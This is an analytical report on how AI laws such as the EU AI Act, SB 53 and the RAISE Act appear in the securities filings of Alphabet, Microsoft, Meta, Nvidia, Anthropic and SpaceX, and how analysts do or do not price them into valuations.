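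Meta's remarks on AI law are the hardest to separate from its remarks on other laws, because they are spread across several long risk factors. Its strongest statement about delay is that compliance work has already slowed the launch of new features and will continue to do so. In this risk factor, Meta names the EU AI Act alongside European privacy law, the Digital Markets Act, American laws on young people's use of social media and an FTC privacy order that took effect in 2020. Several of these are years older than the AI Act, so they probably caused most of the past delay, though Meta doesn't say how much.

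Microsoft gives AI a separate entry in a list of seven areas, but it covers some of the rules that affect its AI business elsewhere. It discusses American export rules for AI under trade, and reports that shifting policy, together with tariffs and disputes over sanctions, has already raised its costs. It warns of copyright claims over AI training under intellectual property, and says it may have to redesign the affected products or stop selling them. Its data centres face state and local moratoriums, which it covers under infrastructure. These moratoriums could slow the growth of Microsoft's AI services more than the duty to publish a safety report would, though they are not AI laws in the usual sense.

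Alphabet divides the subject in a similar way. Under privacy, it lists laws that limit the use of data for AI training. Under copyright, it warns that EU court challenges to the text and data mining exception, which lets companies copy works to analyse them, could harm parts of its business. An investor who reads only the entry on AI would miss both risks, even though developers cannot build models without training data.

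Nvidia writes much more about export controls than about AI law. Its annual report covers AI law in about 150 words, in a paragraph that moves on to tariffs and import duties. Its May 2026 quarterly report discusses export controls in more detail and names a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which could bar cloud companies from serving customers with Chinese parent companies. Nvidia warned that the bill could have a material impact on its business if passed. None of the four companies names a pending bill in its passage on AI law.

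Nvidia also told investors in May that draft bills had already affected its business without becoming law. American legislators had proposed making certain features mandatory in its chips. China's government then publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. An estimate based on the bills' chances of passing would have missed this loss.

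### What has changed since the filings for 2023 and 2024?

The dates of the laws show which passages must be new. When Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia filed their annual reports in early 2024, the EU AI Act was still a bill and no American state had a frontier AI law. A year later the Act was in force, but its duties for general-purpose models had not begun. Alphabet's 10-K for 2025 was the first that could cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and the 1,000 state bills of 2025. Nvidia's statement that state laws had taken effect on 1 January 2026 is equally recent.

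Microsoft has also changed its warnings about trade, and now says that a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule could harm its business. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025 to limit exports of AI chips and models by country, and the Trump administration withdrew it a few months later. Microsoft's reports for the years to June 2023 and June 2024 predate the rule, so they could not have included this warning.

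The warnings also cover more subjects than before. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities in filings up to the 2024 reporting year. Alphabet now describes two laws on that subject, and Microsoft lists frontier model safety as an area of regulation. Both companies present it as something governments are regulating, without telling investors in these passages that one of their own models might be dangerous enough for a regulator to stop.

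In their passages on AI law, the companies still describe almost every harm as something that "may" or "could" happen, even though the laws have become more concrete. Nvidia is a partial exception. It reports that some governments "have imposed" restrictions on the hardware, software and systems used to develop frontier models, but it too describes the effects on its own business as possibilities. In their warnings about privacy, competition and trade, by contrast, the companies repeatedly report harm that has already occurred.

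None of the four companies had changed "could" to "has" in these filings, which suggests that AI law had not by then cost any of them an amount their lawyers thought worth reporting. This is weak evidence, because companies can leave out small costs, and the salaries of compliance staff are too small to stand out in accounts of this size. Meta's outdated phrase about the EU Act also shows that the wording of filings can lag well behind events.

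### Do the differences follow each company's business?

Microsoft sells cloud services and AI models to customers in many countries, so restrictions on cross-border access would threaten it directly. It also warns that trade disputes are speeding up "sovereignty initiatives", in which foreign governments and customers try to depend less on American suppliers. Its customers' legal duties could bring it business, however. Microsoft says its success in cloud and AI depends partly on helping customers meet their own compliance needs, and a customer with new duties under the AI Act may prefer a supplier that can handle some of the work.

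Nvidia, too, warns most about rules that could affect its sales. It gives the most space to the export controls that have cost it revenue, and its short passage on AI law is mainly about whether customers will keep building data centres. Nvidia does release AI models, but a rule that delayed them would reduce its income far less than one that delayed its customers' purchases.

Meta fits the pattern only if regulation other than AI law is included. Its most detailed European warnings concern personalised advertising, which brings in most of its revenue. In April 2025 the European Commission ruled that Meta broke the Digital Markets Act by offering a paid subscription as the alternative to personalised advertising. Meta has appealed, and it warns that further changes could significantly affect its European revenue. It has faced no comparable ruling under the AI Act. Meta therefore has good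 reason to give more space to advertising rules, which already put pressure on its European income, than to rules on AI products that earn much less.

Alphabet fits this pattern less well. It earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising, so its business resembles Meta's more than Microsoft's. Alphabet and Meta both train frontier models and exceed the revenue threshold in the California and New York laws many times over. Yet Alphabet names both laws, while Meta names neither in its warnings about AI. The difference probably has more to do with how the two legal departments write than with how much the laws could cost.

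Timing may also explain part of Microsoft's warning. Its lawyers finished their text months after the other companies' lawyers did. By then, a possible executive order on sharing new models with the government had already appeared among the risks to Anthropic's share sale, and restrictions on advanced models may have looked more likely. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia should file their next 10-Ks in early 2027. If all three add a similar warning, timing will be a better explanation than Microsoft's cloud business.

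### What would investors need to estimate the cost?

The warnings lack three numbers that an estimate would require: the cost of complying with AI law, the revenue that depends on the regulated models, and the chance that a regulator will act. The nearest substitute for the compliance cost is Meta's 2025 spending forecast. Meta (2025) expected total expenses of $114 billion to $119 billion and included "regulation and compliance" among the priority areas in which it was adding technical staff. That category covers privacy and competition law as well as AI. The forecast range was also $5 billion wide, so even a billion-dollar bill for AI compliance could have gone unnoticed.

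Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. Microsoft (2026) reported $331.8 billion for the year to June, for a maximum of about $10 billion. Actual fines would probably be much smaller. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was only about 1% of the company's revenue in the previous year.

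Lost sales could cost more than a fine, but they are harder for outsiders to estimate. The companies report sales by region and by line of business, but don't separate out European sales of AI services. Current sales would also understate the loss from a delay to a fast-growing business. Microsoft reported that revenue from its Azure cloud platform and other cloud services grew 43% in the quarter to June 2026, though not all of that is from AI.

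The same companies do publish figures when a government has acted against them specifically. Microsoft reports that the US tax authority is seeking $28.9 billion plus penalties and interest for the years 2004 to 2013. When the US government began requiring licences for exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge in its results for that quarter. Both companies had something definite to count, either a tax demand or chips they could no longer sell as planned. The first comparable figure for AI law will probably appear only after a regulator has fined one of these companies heavily or stopped one of its products.

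## What did Anthropic and SpaceX tell buyers of their shares?

Anthropic and SpaceX both warned buyers that governments could restrict what they sell, and in both cases officials had already begun to act. Anthropic also warned that the rules it campaigns for could slow its own growth. The passages on AI law from Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia do not include this warning.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The risk factors contain 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, according to a count cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Much of the text is standard, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". The warnings about government are more specific, because Anthropic had spent much of 2026 in disputes with the US government.

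### Being regulated

Anthropic's most conventional warning is that new rules may raise its costs or limit its products. According to Zhou's (2026) summary in *The China Clause*, the company also warns that strict regulation in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors elsewhere develop and sell products faster. Anthropic's loss would then depend on how much stricter Western rules are than those elsewhere, as well as on the rules themselves. The US government could also stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China, or make it build technical controls to keep them out.

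In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended all customers' access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warns in its filing that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover other models. It also discloses that it has reported its own export violations to the government and that outsiders have got around its controls. Nvidia had already reported losses from export controls on chips, but the June restrictions applied to the AI models themselves.

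Anthropic might also struggle to insure itself against liability for a disaster. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a law made developers pay for such harm, as the duty of care in the Senate draft might, shareholders would therefore bear much of the cost, up to the full value of their shares.

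### Being singled out

Anthropic also warns that officials may treat it worse than its competitors because of its views. It says it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" through investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions or visa decisions about its staff (quoted in Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). In the filing, Anthropic also says that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted" criticism from influential politicians. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, points out that the filing does not name President Trump.

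The main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

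According to Nolan, the filing warns that the damage could extend beyond lost federal contracts, because private customers may delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, whoever wins in court. Stanciuc lists other disputes and risks that the filing discloses, including an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, a White House framework covering models before release, and possible antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

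Openness about safety can also attract regulatory scrutiny. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the filing as stating that regulators "have and could continue to" use the company's disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. If so, a developer that publishes more about its models' dangers than the law requires takes on some extra regulatory risk.

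Being singled out could be especially expensive, because a delay costs a developer far more when its rivals are not delayed (more than five times as much in the one-product model above).

### Getting the rules it asks for

The most unusual warning is about Anthropic's own lobbying. The company says it has supported, and will probably continue to support, rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Shareholders would bear this cost if the lobbying succeeded. Lansing, citing Politico, describes a bill Anthropic has promoted to legislators that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Like the Senate draft, the bill would create a small chance of a very expensive delay for developers.

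The same lobbying might also help the company, because rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost it less than they would cost rivals that had to change their practices. The risk factors won't include an assessment of that advantage, because Item 105 covers only risks. The warning is therefore poor evidence about whether Anthropic expects to lose overall from the rules it supports.

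Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could do little to stop the campaign. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to the S-1's cover pages, and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic does not promise to change course.

### Why standards for AI-driven research bear on growth

Anthropic supports industry-wide standards, mainly on the use of AI to speed up AI development. It wants to keep the abilities of AI systems from advancing faster than the safety and security practices they need. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that such standards would apply to it too and could "affect how and when we develop or release new models".

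This matters to investors because Anthropic's plans depend on the same kind of acceleration. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", in which AI systems help build better ones, as the company's core business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in the filing that it would lose to its rivals without it. The company is therefore asking for limits on the process it expects to keep it competitive.

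The one-product model roughly estimates that if a standard slowed the growth in cash flow from 100% to 50% a year from the start, the product's value would fall from $21.0 billion to $9.3 billion, a loss of 56%. That is slightly more than the loss from a one-year delay imposed on one company, even though sales would never stop. The calculation exaggerates the loss from an industry-wide standard, because slower rivals would leave Anthropic's models competitive for longer.

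Whether a standard covers the whole industry therefore matters a great deal. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept some outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will not slow down unless others do. The wording Lansing quotes is consistent with this. In its general warning about advocacy, Anthropic says the rules it supports could slow its growth "relative to competitors", but it leaves out those words in the passage on industry-wide standards, though the omission may be accidental. Even a standard for every American developer might leave Chinese ones free to continue, in which case the danger of foreign competition that Zhou describes would remain.

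Anthropic's contracts would make a slowdown more expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. If Anthropic had to keep paying for the computers, it would save little by training less, unless it could use them to serve customers or rent them out.

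### What the first amendment added

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, mainly to add third-quarter results. The amendment also filled in the $895.4 billion total, which the October version had left blank, and changed the risk factors. According to Rijo, the company now expected that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

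The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous abilities in its models. Meeting the definition may bring extra safety rules into effect. Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The new text also suggests that standards for AI-driven research would affect work Anthropic is already doing if governments adopted them soon.

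The regulatory warnings quoted by Lansing, Stanciuc, Zhou and Rahman do not estimate the cost of any of these risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the visa warning does not give the number of employees concerned. Rahman therefore used government data, which show 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic from fiscal year 2021 to 2026. The amended prospectus does put figures on other costs, attributing the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The company could count those costs, but it would have had to forecast the cost of a law that did not exist, and its forecast would not have had the safe harbour that protects forecasts in later reports.

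### What SpaceX said about xAI and Grok

SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI had taken over the social network X the year before. Buyers of SpaceX shares were therefore exposed to the legal problems of Grok and X as well as to the rocket business.

SpaceX warned in a draft prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Agencies around the world were "actively investigating and making inquiries" about social media or the use of AI, on subjects that included advertising, consumer protection and harmful content. This warning is more definite than those of the four established companies,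 none of which predicted that AI law would force it out of a market.

The public version followed on 20 May. It singled out Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters. According to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026), SpaceX told investors that these modes could produce explicit content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", infringe intellectual property and damage its reputation. SpaceX has more control over this risk than Anthropic has over a president's opinion of Anthropic, because SpaceX could withdraw the two modes and give up whatever they earn. Investigations into past images would still continue.

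Among laws specific to AI, SpaceX named the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Alphabet's annual report names the same three. These laws matter less to SpaceX as a whole, because its rocket and satellite businesses don't depend on permission to release a model.

SpaceX disclosed that by December 2025 it had set aside $530 million for possible losses from litigation, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That was about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation that Reuters said the company was expected to seek. The figure covers disputes already under way, only some of which involve Grok, and does not estimate what SpaceX would lose if a country banned the chatbot.

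Investors also could not easily work out how much of SpaceX's value depended on xAI. SOC Investment Group, an investor organisation, complained that the filing left out a post in which Elon Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group also objected that SpaceX had not discussed whether to test xAI's assets for a fall in value. Without a reliable value for xAI, investors with a good estimate of how badly a law would hurt the chatbot would still struggle to estimate the effect on SpaceX shares.

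### How critics read Anthropic's warnings

Critics disagree about how much value to place on the frankness of Anthropic's filing. In *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, Bonifacic (2026) thinks the company has good reason to worry about future regulation. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Mowshowitz is right, shareholders may face more voluntary delays than the risk factors suggest.

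Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing treats harms to the public mainly as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills among workers who use it. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" and argues that harms to the public may eventually become costs to shareholders. Lawsuits and new laws are the obvious ways this could happen, so a fuller account of public harm could also help investors judge regulatory risk.

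Lansing is more suspicious, and argues that Anthropic presents itself as a supporter of regulation while trying to keep control of the rules. The filing fits this reading, but it would also fit a sincere campaign, because lawyers would have to disclose the costs of successful lobbying either way.

Defenders of the filing can reply that the liability rules for offerings encourage lawyers to include even remote risks in an S-1. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that companies often warn about changes in regulation. The length of the risk factors is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects trouble.

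This reply works less well for passages that report past events. Lawyers' caution can't explain away the failures in export compliance that Anthropic admits.

### What the offering price can show

Investors bought the shares eagerly despite the warnings. On 18 November Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

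The price doesn't show whether buyers ignored the regulatory risk. If that risk had led them to reduce their offers by 3%, they would have paid $83 instead of about $85.60. An outsider couldn't distinguish this from a sale in which nobody had thought about regulation and buyers had arrived at $83 for other reasons. The discount of about $2.60 would also be small compared with the $8 width of the expected range.

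The final price was above the proposed range because demand was stronger than the bankers had expected, perhaps owing to Anthropic's growth. This does not mean that buyers dismissed the bad news, since the bankers already knew about it when they proposed the range. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that much of what drew attention in the S-1 had leaked weeks earlier. The News International had reported the warning about customers on 2 October, and the Pentagon dispute had been public since February.

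The opposite conclusion, that buyers had weighed the risk and priced it in, is no safer. Few buyers can have read all 69,800 words, and Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that share prices have often been slow to reflect changes in the text of filings. The offering also covered only about 5% of the company's value, so a relatively small group of enthusiastic investors could set the price while sceptics stayed away. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", and mentioned uncertainty about competition and the size of the market, but not regulation.

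Even a fall in value around the time of the filing would have been hard to interpret. Mowshowitz reported on 28 October that traders betting on prediction markets had marked Anthropic down by about 4%, and attributed the fall to slower revenue growth in the third quarter. Anthropic had published its risk factors only two days before that report. Measuring what investors think a rule would cost requires seeing how the share price moves after news that changes the chance of the rule and little else.

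## How do analysts treat the EU AI Act and state AI laws?

If analysts mention the EU AI Act and state AI laws at all, they usually do so in the text of their reports without changing their estimates of a company's value. They pay closer attention to limits on data centres because their sales forecasts already depend on computing capacity. Companies rarely estimate the cost of AI law in their filings, so analysts would be the natural people to do it, but few have published such estimates.

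### Five ways to put a rule into a valuation

A new rule can enter an analyst's forecast of discounted cash flows in five ways.

- The analyst can add a cost line. At a 10% discount rate, a compliance bill of $100 million a year that never grew or ended would take $1 billion off a company's value.
- The analyst can lower the revenue forecast for a region. This suits a rule that closes or delays a market, but it requires an estimate of how much the company would have sold there.
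- The analyst can value the company as if the rule had taken effect and weight the result by the chance that it will. This works best for a bill that will probably fail but would be very costly if it passed.
- The analyst can raise the discount rate. This is quick, but readers can't tell which rule the analyst had in mind or how much damage it would do.
- The analyst can describe the rule in words and leave the numbers alone.

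An analyst who adjusts a valuation for the same rule in two ways can count the same loss twice. If they have already lowered their forecast of European sales because of the AI Act, a higher discount rate is justified only if the Act also adds a risk that investors can't diversify away.

### What named analysts have done

The research firm Morningstar published a detailed valuation of Anthropic on 9 November 2026, ten days before the shares began trading. *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) values the company at $1.7 trillion in the base case, $3 trillion in an optimistic case and $500 billion in a pessimistic one. Revenue grows by 47% a year for five years in the base case, more than 60% in the optimistic case and 22% in the pessimistic one. The pessimistic case assumes that businesses adopt AI slowly and that models improve more gradually. A strict law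 could cause either, but Khan attributes slow adoption to the cost and risk of replacing established ways of working.

Analysts could easily add regulation to these scenarios. Each percentage point of probability moved from the base case to the pessimistic case lowers the weighted average by $12 billion, so an analyst who thought a new licensing law made the pessimistic case five points more likely would cut the estimate by $60 billion.

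Khan also gives Anthropic a "Very High" uncertainty rating, so Morningstar requires a larger discount before it calls the shares cheap. Regulatory risk may be part of that rating, but investors can't separate it from doubts about competition or demand.

Another Morningstar article, *Anthropic's S-1* (Hawthorne, 2026), picks out three sets of warnings from the prospectus, including one on governance and dealings with the government. Six days later, also for Morningstar, Hawthorne (2026) said in *3 Key Questions Anthropic IPO Investors Should Ask* that the debate about the company's financial future centred on adoption, capabilities and whether Anthropic can keep the value it creates. Regulation is not one of the three questions, though it could affect all of them.

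Sustainalytics, Morningstar's environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings business, comes closer to scoring the problem. It rates Anthropic's ESG risk as high, and Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, links the rating to concerns about AI governance. A fund may avoid a company with a high risk score or invest less in it, but the score doesn't estimate the risk in dollars.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, who covers Anthropic for the data firm PitchBook, said, "I don't think regulatory is a hurdle, per se." Rolfes argued that rules only set the standard a company must meet in each country, and considered computing power and energy the biggest hurdles. Later in the interview, however, Rolfes listed tighter regulation and slower deployments among the possible consequences of an AI failure, and wanted Anthropic's prospectus to show whether stronger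 safeguards could slow product releases. Rolfes seems to regard existing rules as routine but the rules that might follow an accident as an investment risk.

The clearest use of a revenue forecast concerns a voluntary delay by Anthropic. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model until January. Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian did not expect "material impacts" on revenue unless the delays lengthened, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). He thought expectations already allowed for short delays, given Anthropic's record. This is a useful guide to how a broker would treat a brief regulatory delay, though Anthropic might not be able to choose when such a delay ended.

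Barclays' credit strategists came closest to adding a cost line for regulation, but they gave no figure for it. According to 华尔街见闻's *AI交易何时企稳？* (2026), a Chinese report on several banks' research after the November elections, they expected stricter permits and closer scrutiny from utility regulators to delay data centres and raise their cost without eliminating the case for building them. They also noted that Meta and Oracle had recently paid up to 0.3 percentage points of extra yield to sell new bonds. At 0.3 points, the extra yield on a $10 billion bond would cost $30 million a year, ten times the maximum penalty for a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act. But the extra yield reflected investors' concern about how much the technology companies keep borrowing, and the strategists did not attribute it to AI law.

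Arguments for a higher discount rate tend to be less precise. After the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026) argued that unclear standards create uncertainty, which "often lowers valuations". This is plausible, but a dispute that affects only one company should lower the forecast of its cash flows and leave the discount rate almost unchanged.

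Analysts have treated the AI Act itself similarly. When the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, the investor site TipRanks called the Act's progress a "blow" to Meta and Alphabet in *EU’s New AI Framework Sparks Investor Worry for U.S. Tech Giants*. The code helps developers show that they comply with duties already in the Act, so publishing it may have lowered their costs.

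| Analyst or publisher | Subject | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, Morningstar | Anthropic's value | Scenarios based on adoption and capability | $500 billion to $3 trillion |
| Arounian, Wedbush | Anthropic's own training delay | Revenue forecast | No material change expected |
| Barclays credit strategists | Limits on data centres | Higher costs and delays, in words | Investment continues |
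| Lupu, on Sustainalytics' rating | AI governance | Separate risk score | High risk |
| Rolfes, PitchBook | Regulation in general | Discussion in words | Not a hurdle in itself |
| 24/7 Wall St. | Unclear federal standards | Argument for a discount | Lower valuation, no amount |

Credit-rating agencies judge whether a company will repay its debts, so they care less than shareholders about lost growth. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs have been lobbying the agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings, according to a Financial Times report cited in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. The doubts GlobalCapital describes are about computing costs, which are rising about as fast as revenue, and large obligations that don't always count as debt. AI law could still matter to a lender if it stopped a major product, because Anthropic has large computing commitments.

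### How do the fines compare with a delay?

The EU AI Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, national authorities can impose fines of up to 7% or €35 million. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for repeat violations.

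Anthropic's shares traded at around $110 on 1 December, about a third above the offering price, valuing the company at about $2.0 trillion. GlobalCapital notes that the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July, and the table uses that figure for annual turnover.

The table's estimate for a delay assumes that Europe provides 20% of Anthropic's revenue and that the delayed product accounts for half of European sales, though the split by product and region would differ from one launch to another. On these assumptions, a three-month delay would postpone $1.6 billion of revenue. Rolfes estimated before the offering that Anthropic kept 44% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, which would make the lost profit about $0.7 billion.

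| Event | Cost | Share of a $2.0 trillion value |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53, maximum penalty | $1 million | 0.00005% |
| One repeat violation of the RAISE Act, maximum penalty | $3 million | 0.00015% |
| Three-month European delay, sales then recover fully | $0.7 billion | 0.04% |
| AI Act, 3% ceiling | $2.0 billion | 0.10% |
| AI Act, 7% ceiling | $4.6 billion | 0.23% |
| Three-month European delay, product stays three months behind | $18 billion | 0.9% |

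New York would have to prove 650 repeat violations by Anthropic to match the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover. That maximum is only a thousandth of the company's market value. A 10% chance of paying it is an expected loss of a ten-thousandth of that value, which is too little for a sensible analyst to change a price target.

The Act also bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its sales for the whole year were probably lower. A 3% fine imposed in 2026 would therefore have been less than about $270 million. Because the company is growing so fast, the same breach could cost several times as much in 2027.

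The cost of the delay depends on whether sales catch up. If European customers wait and then buy as much as they would have without the delay, the company loses one quarter's profit. If the product stays three months behind, its sales will always be lower than they would have been on the same date, by about 9% at Khan's growth rate of 47% a year. For a business worth $200 billion, a tenth of the company's value, that is a loss of $18 billion. This estimate is high because the gap would narrow as growth slowed.

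An analyst can also accidentally exaggerate the loss by applying a valuation multiple to a one-time shortfall. Khan's base case values Anthropic at about 13 times its 2027 sales. Applying that multiple to $1.6 billion of missing revenue gives a loss of $21 billion, which assumes that the shortfall would recur in every later year. The analyst would have to decide whether the delay was a single event or a sign that every new model would reach Europe late.

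### What did analysts make of the November elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and AI shares fell sharply two days later. Voters also approved limits on data centres in 44 of 47 local ballots, according to 华尔街见闻. David Sekera, Morningstar's chief US market strategist, said investors feared that new Democratic governors would restrict data centres in the states where the centres were growing fastest (Laidley, 2026, *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout*). David Busch of the investment firm Trajan Wealth mentioned data centres and regulation of AI technology in NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026).

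Barclays thought the indiscriminate selling was somewhat overdone. Its policy analysts told investors to distinguish campaign promises from likely policy, and considered a national ban on data centres unlikely because President Trump could veto it. The bank's figures on the states were less reassuring. Of the data-centre projects that US utilities consider highly probable, about 80% will be in states with Democratic governors in 2027, up from less than 30% in 2026. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also cited the veto and reported that analysts expected AI spending to remain strong in 2027.

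Some analysts thought that limits on new building could help companies that already had computing capacity. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs argued that technology companies might bring spending forward to 2027, before the rules changed, and that existing capacity would become more valuable (刘, 2026, *美国“蓝色浪潮”将会限制AI资本投入？*). Deutsche Bank's Edison Yu made a similar case for SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity. SpaceX builds quickly, and its contracts can be cancelled within 90 days, so it could raise its prices if capacity became scarce. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so the same limits could raise its costs.

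In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026), Rebecca Patterson wrote that investors would have to reconsider both the timing and size of AI revenue if policy slowed data centre construction and put more restrictions on models. She did not estimate either change. Khan did not build a regulatory scenario, even though Morningstar published its $1.7 trillion estimate six days after the midterms.

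The prospect of a veto is more reassuring about data-centre restrictions than about laws on AI models. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer predicted that Congress would pass a bill on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). This prediction is compatible with Barclays' view that a national data-centre ban is unlikely, but an analyst who relied on a veto to dismiss both the ban and the bill would underestimate the risk to developers.

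The banks' post-election views, as 华尔街见闻 reports them, do not cover SB 53, the RAISE Act or the federal order against state AI laws. This is unsurprising because the penalties are small. If the order led courts to strike down both state laws, Anthropic would avoid some reporting and a few million dollars in possible fines. The order would matter to a valuation mainly if it stopped states from passing much more expensive laws. It offers little protection against the rules that worried investors in November, because its proposal for federal pre-emption excludes most state rules on data-centre infrastructure.

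### How often does AI regulation come up on earnings calls?

Earnings calls, on which executives present results and answer analysts' questions, should show whether analysts ask about AI law, but the best available evidence is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) built a vocabulary of AI terms from the titles of 159,444 academic papers and measured the share of each call's words and two-word phrases that came from it. Shen also created separate measures for talk about opportunities, regulation and risk.

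The share of words about AI shows which companies discuss it most, but not how many questions concern AI law, and it combines executives' remarks with analysts' questions. Counting those questions directly would require separating the speakers and distinguishing the AI Act from privacy and competition law, which affect many of the same products. Even a direct count could not yet reveal much about the developers most exposed to the rules, because OpenAI is private and Anthropic had been listed for barely two weeks by early December.

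Shen used the measure to test whether investors demand a higher return for regulatory risk. Between 2009 and 2024, in portfolios dominated by large companies, shares of the companies that talked most about AI returned 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points a month more than shares of those that talked least, after adjusting for standard risk factors. Shen interprets this as a premium for regulatory uncertainty.

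That interpretation is hard to accept in full. Even the lower figure is about eight percentage points a year. Adding that to a 10% discount rate would cut the value of the one-product company described earlier by a quarter, from $21.0 billion to $15.8 billion, which seems far too much for rules that were mostly still proposals. Large AI companies also did much better than investors expected in those years, and good surprises raise returns even if investors demand no risk premium. Shen partly answers this objection with expected returns derived from option prices, which show a smaller gap of 0.45 to 0.73 percentage points a month. But that result doesn't show that regulation causes the gap, and another of Shen's tests produced mostly insignificant premiums.

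### Why is the coverage so thin?

The small sums involved best explain the lack of figures on laws already in force. The difference between Khan's optimistic and pessimistic cases is $2.5 trillion, more than a thousand times the 3% fine. An analyst with limited time will learn more by studying customers' budgets than by estimating the cost of a safety report. Analysts still have reason to consider rules that could delay a product, because even a three-month delay in one region could cost far more than the largest fine.

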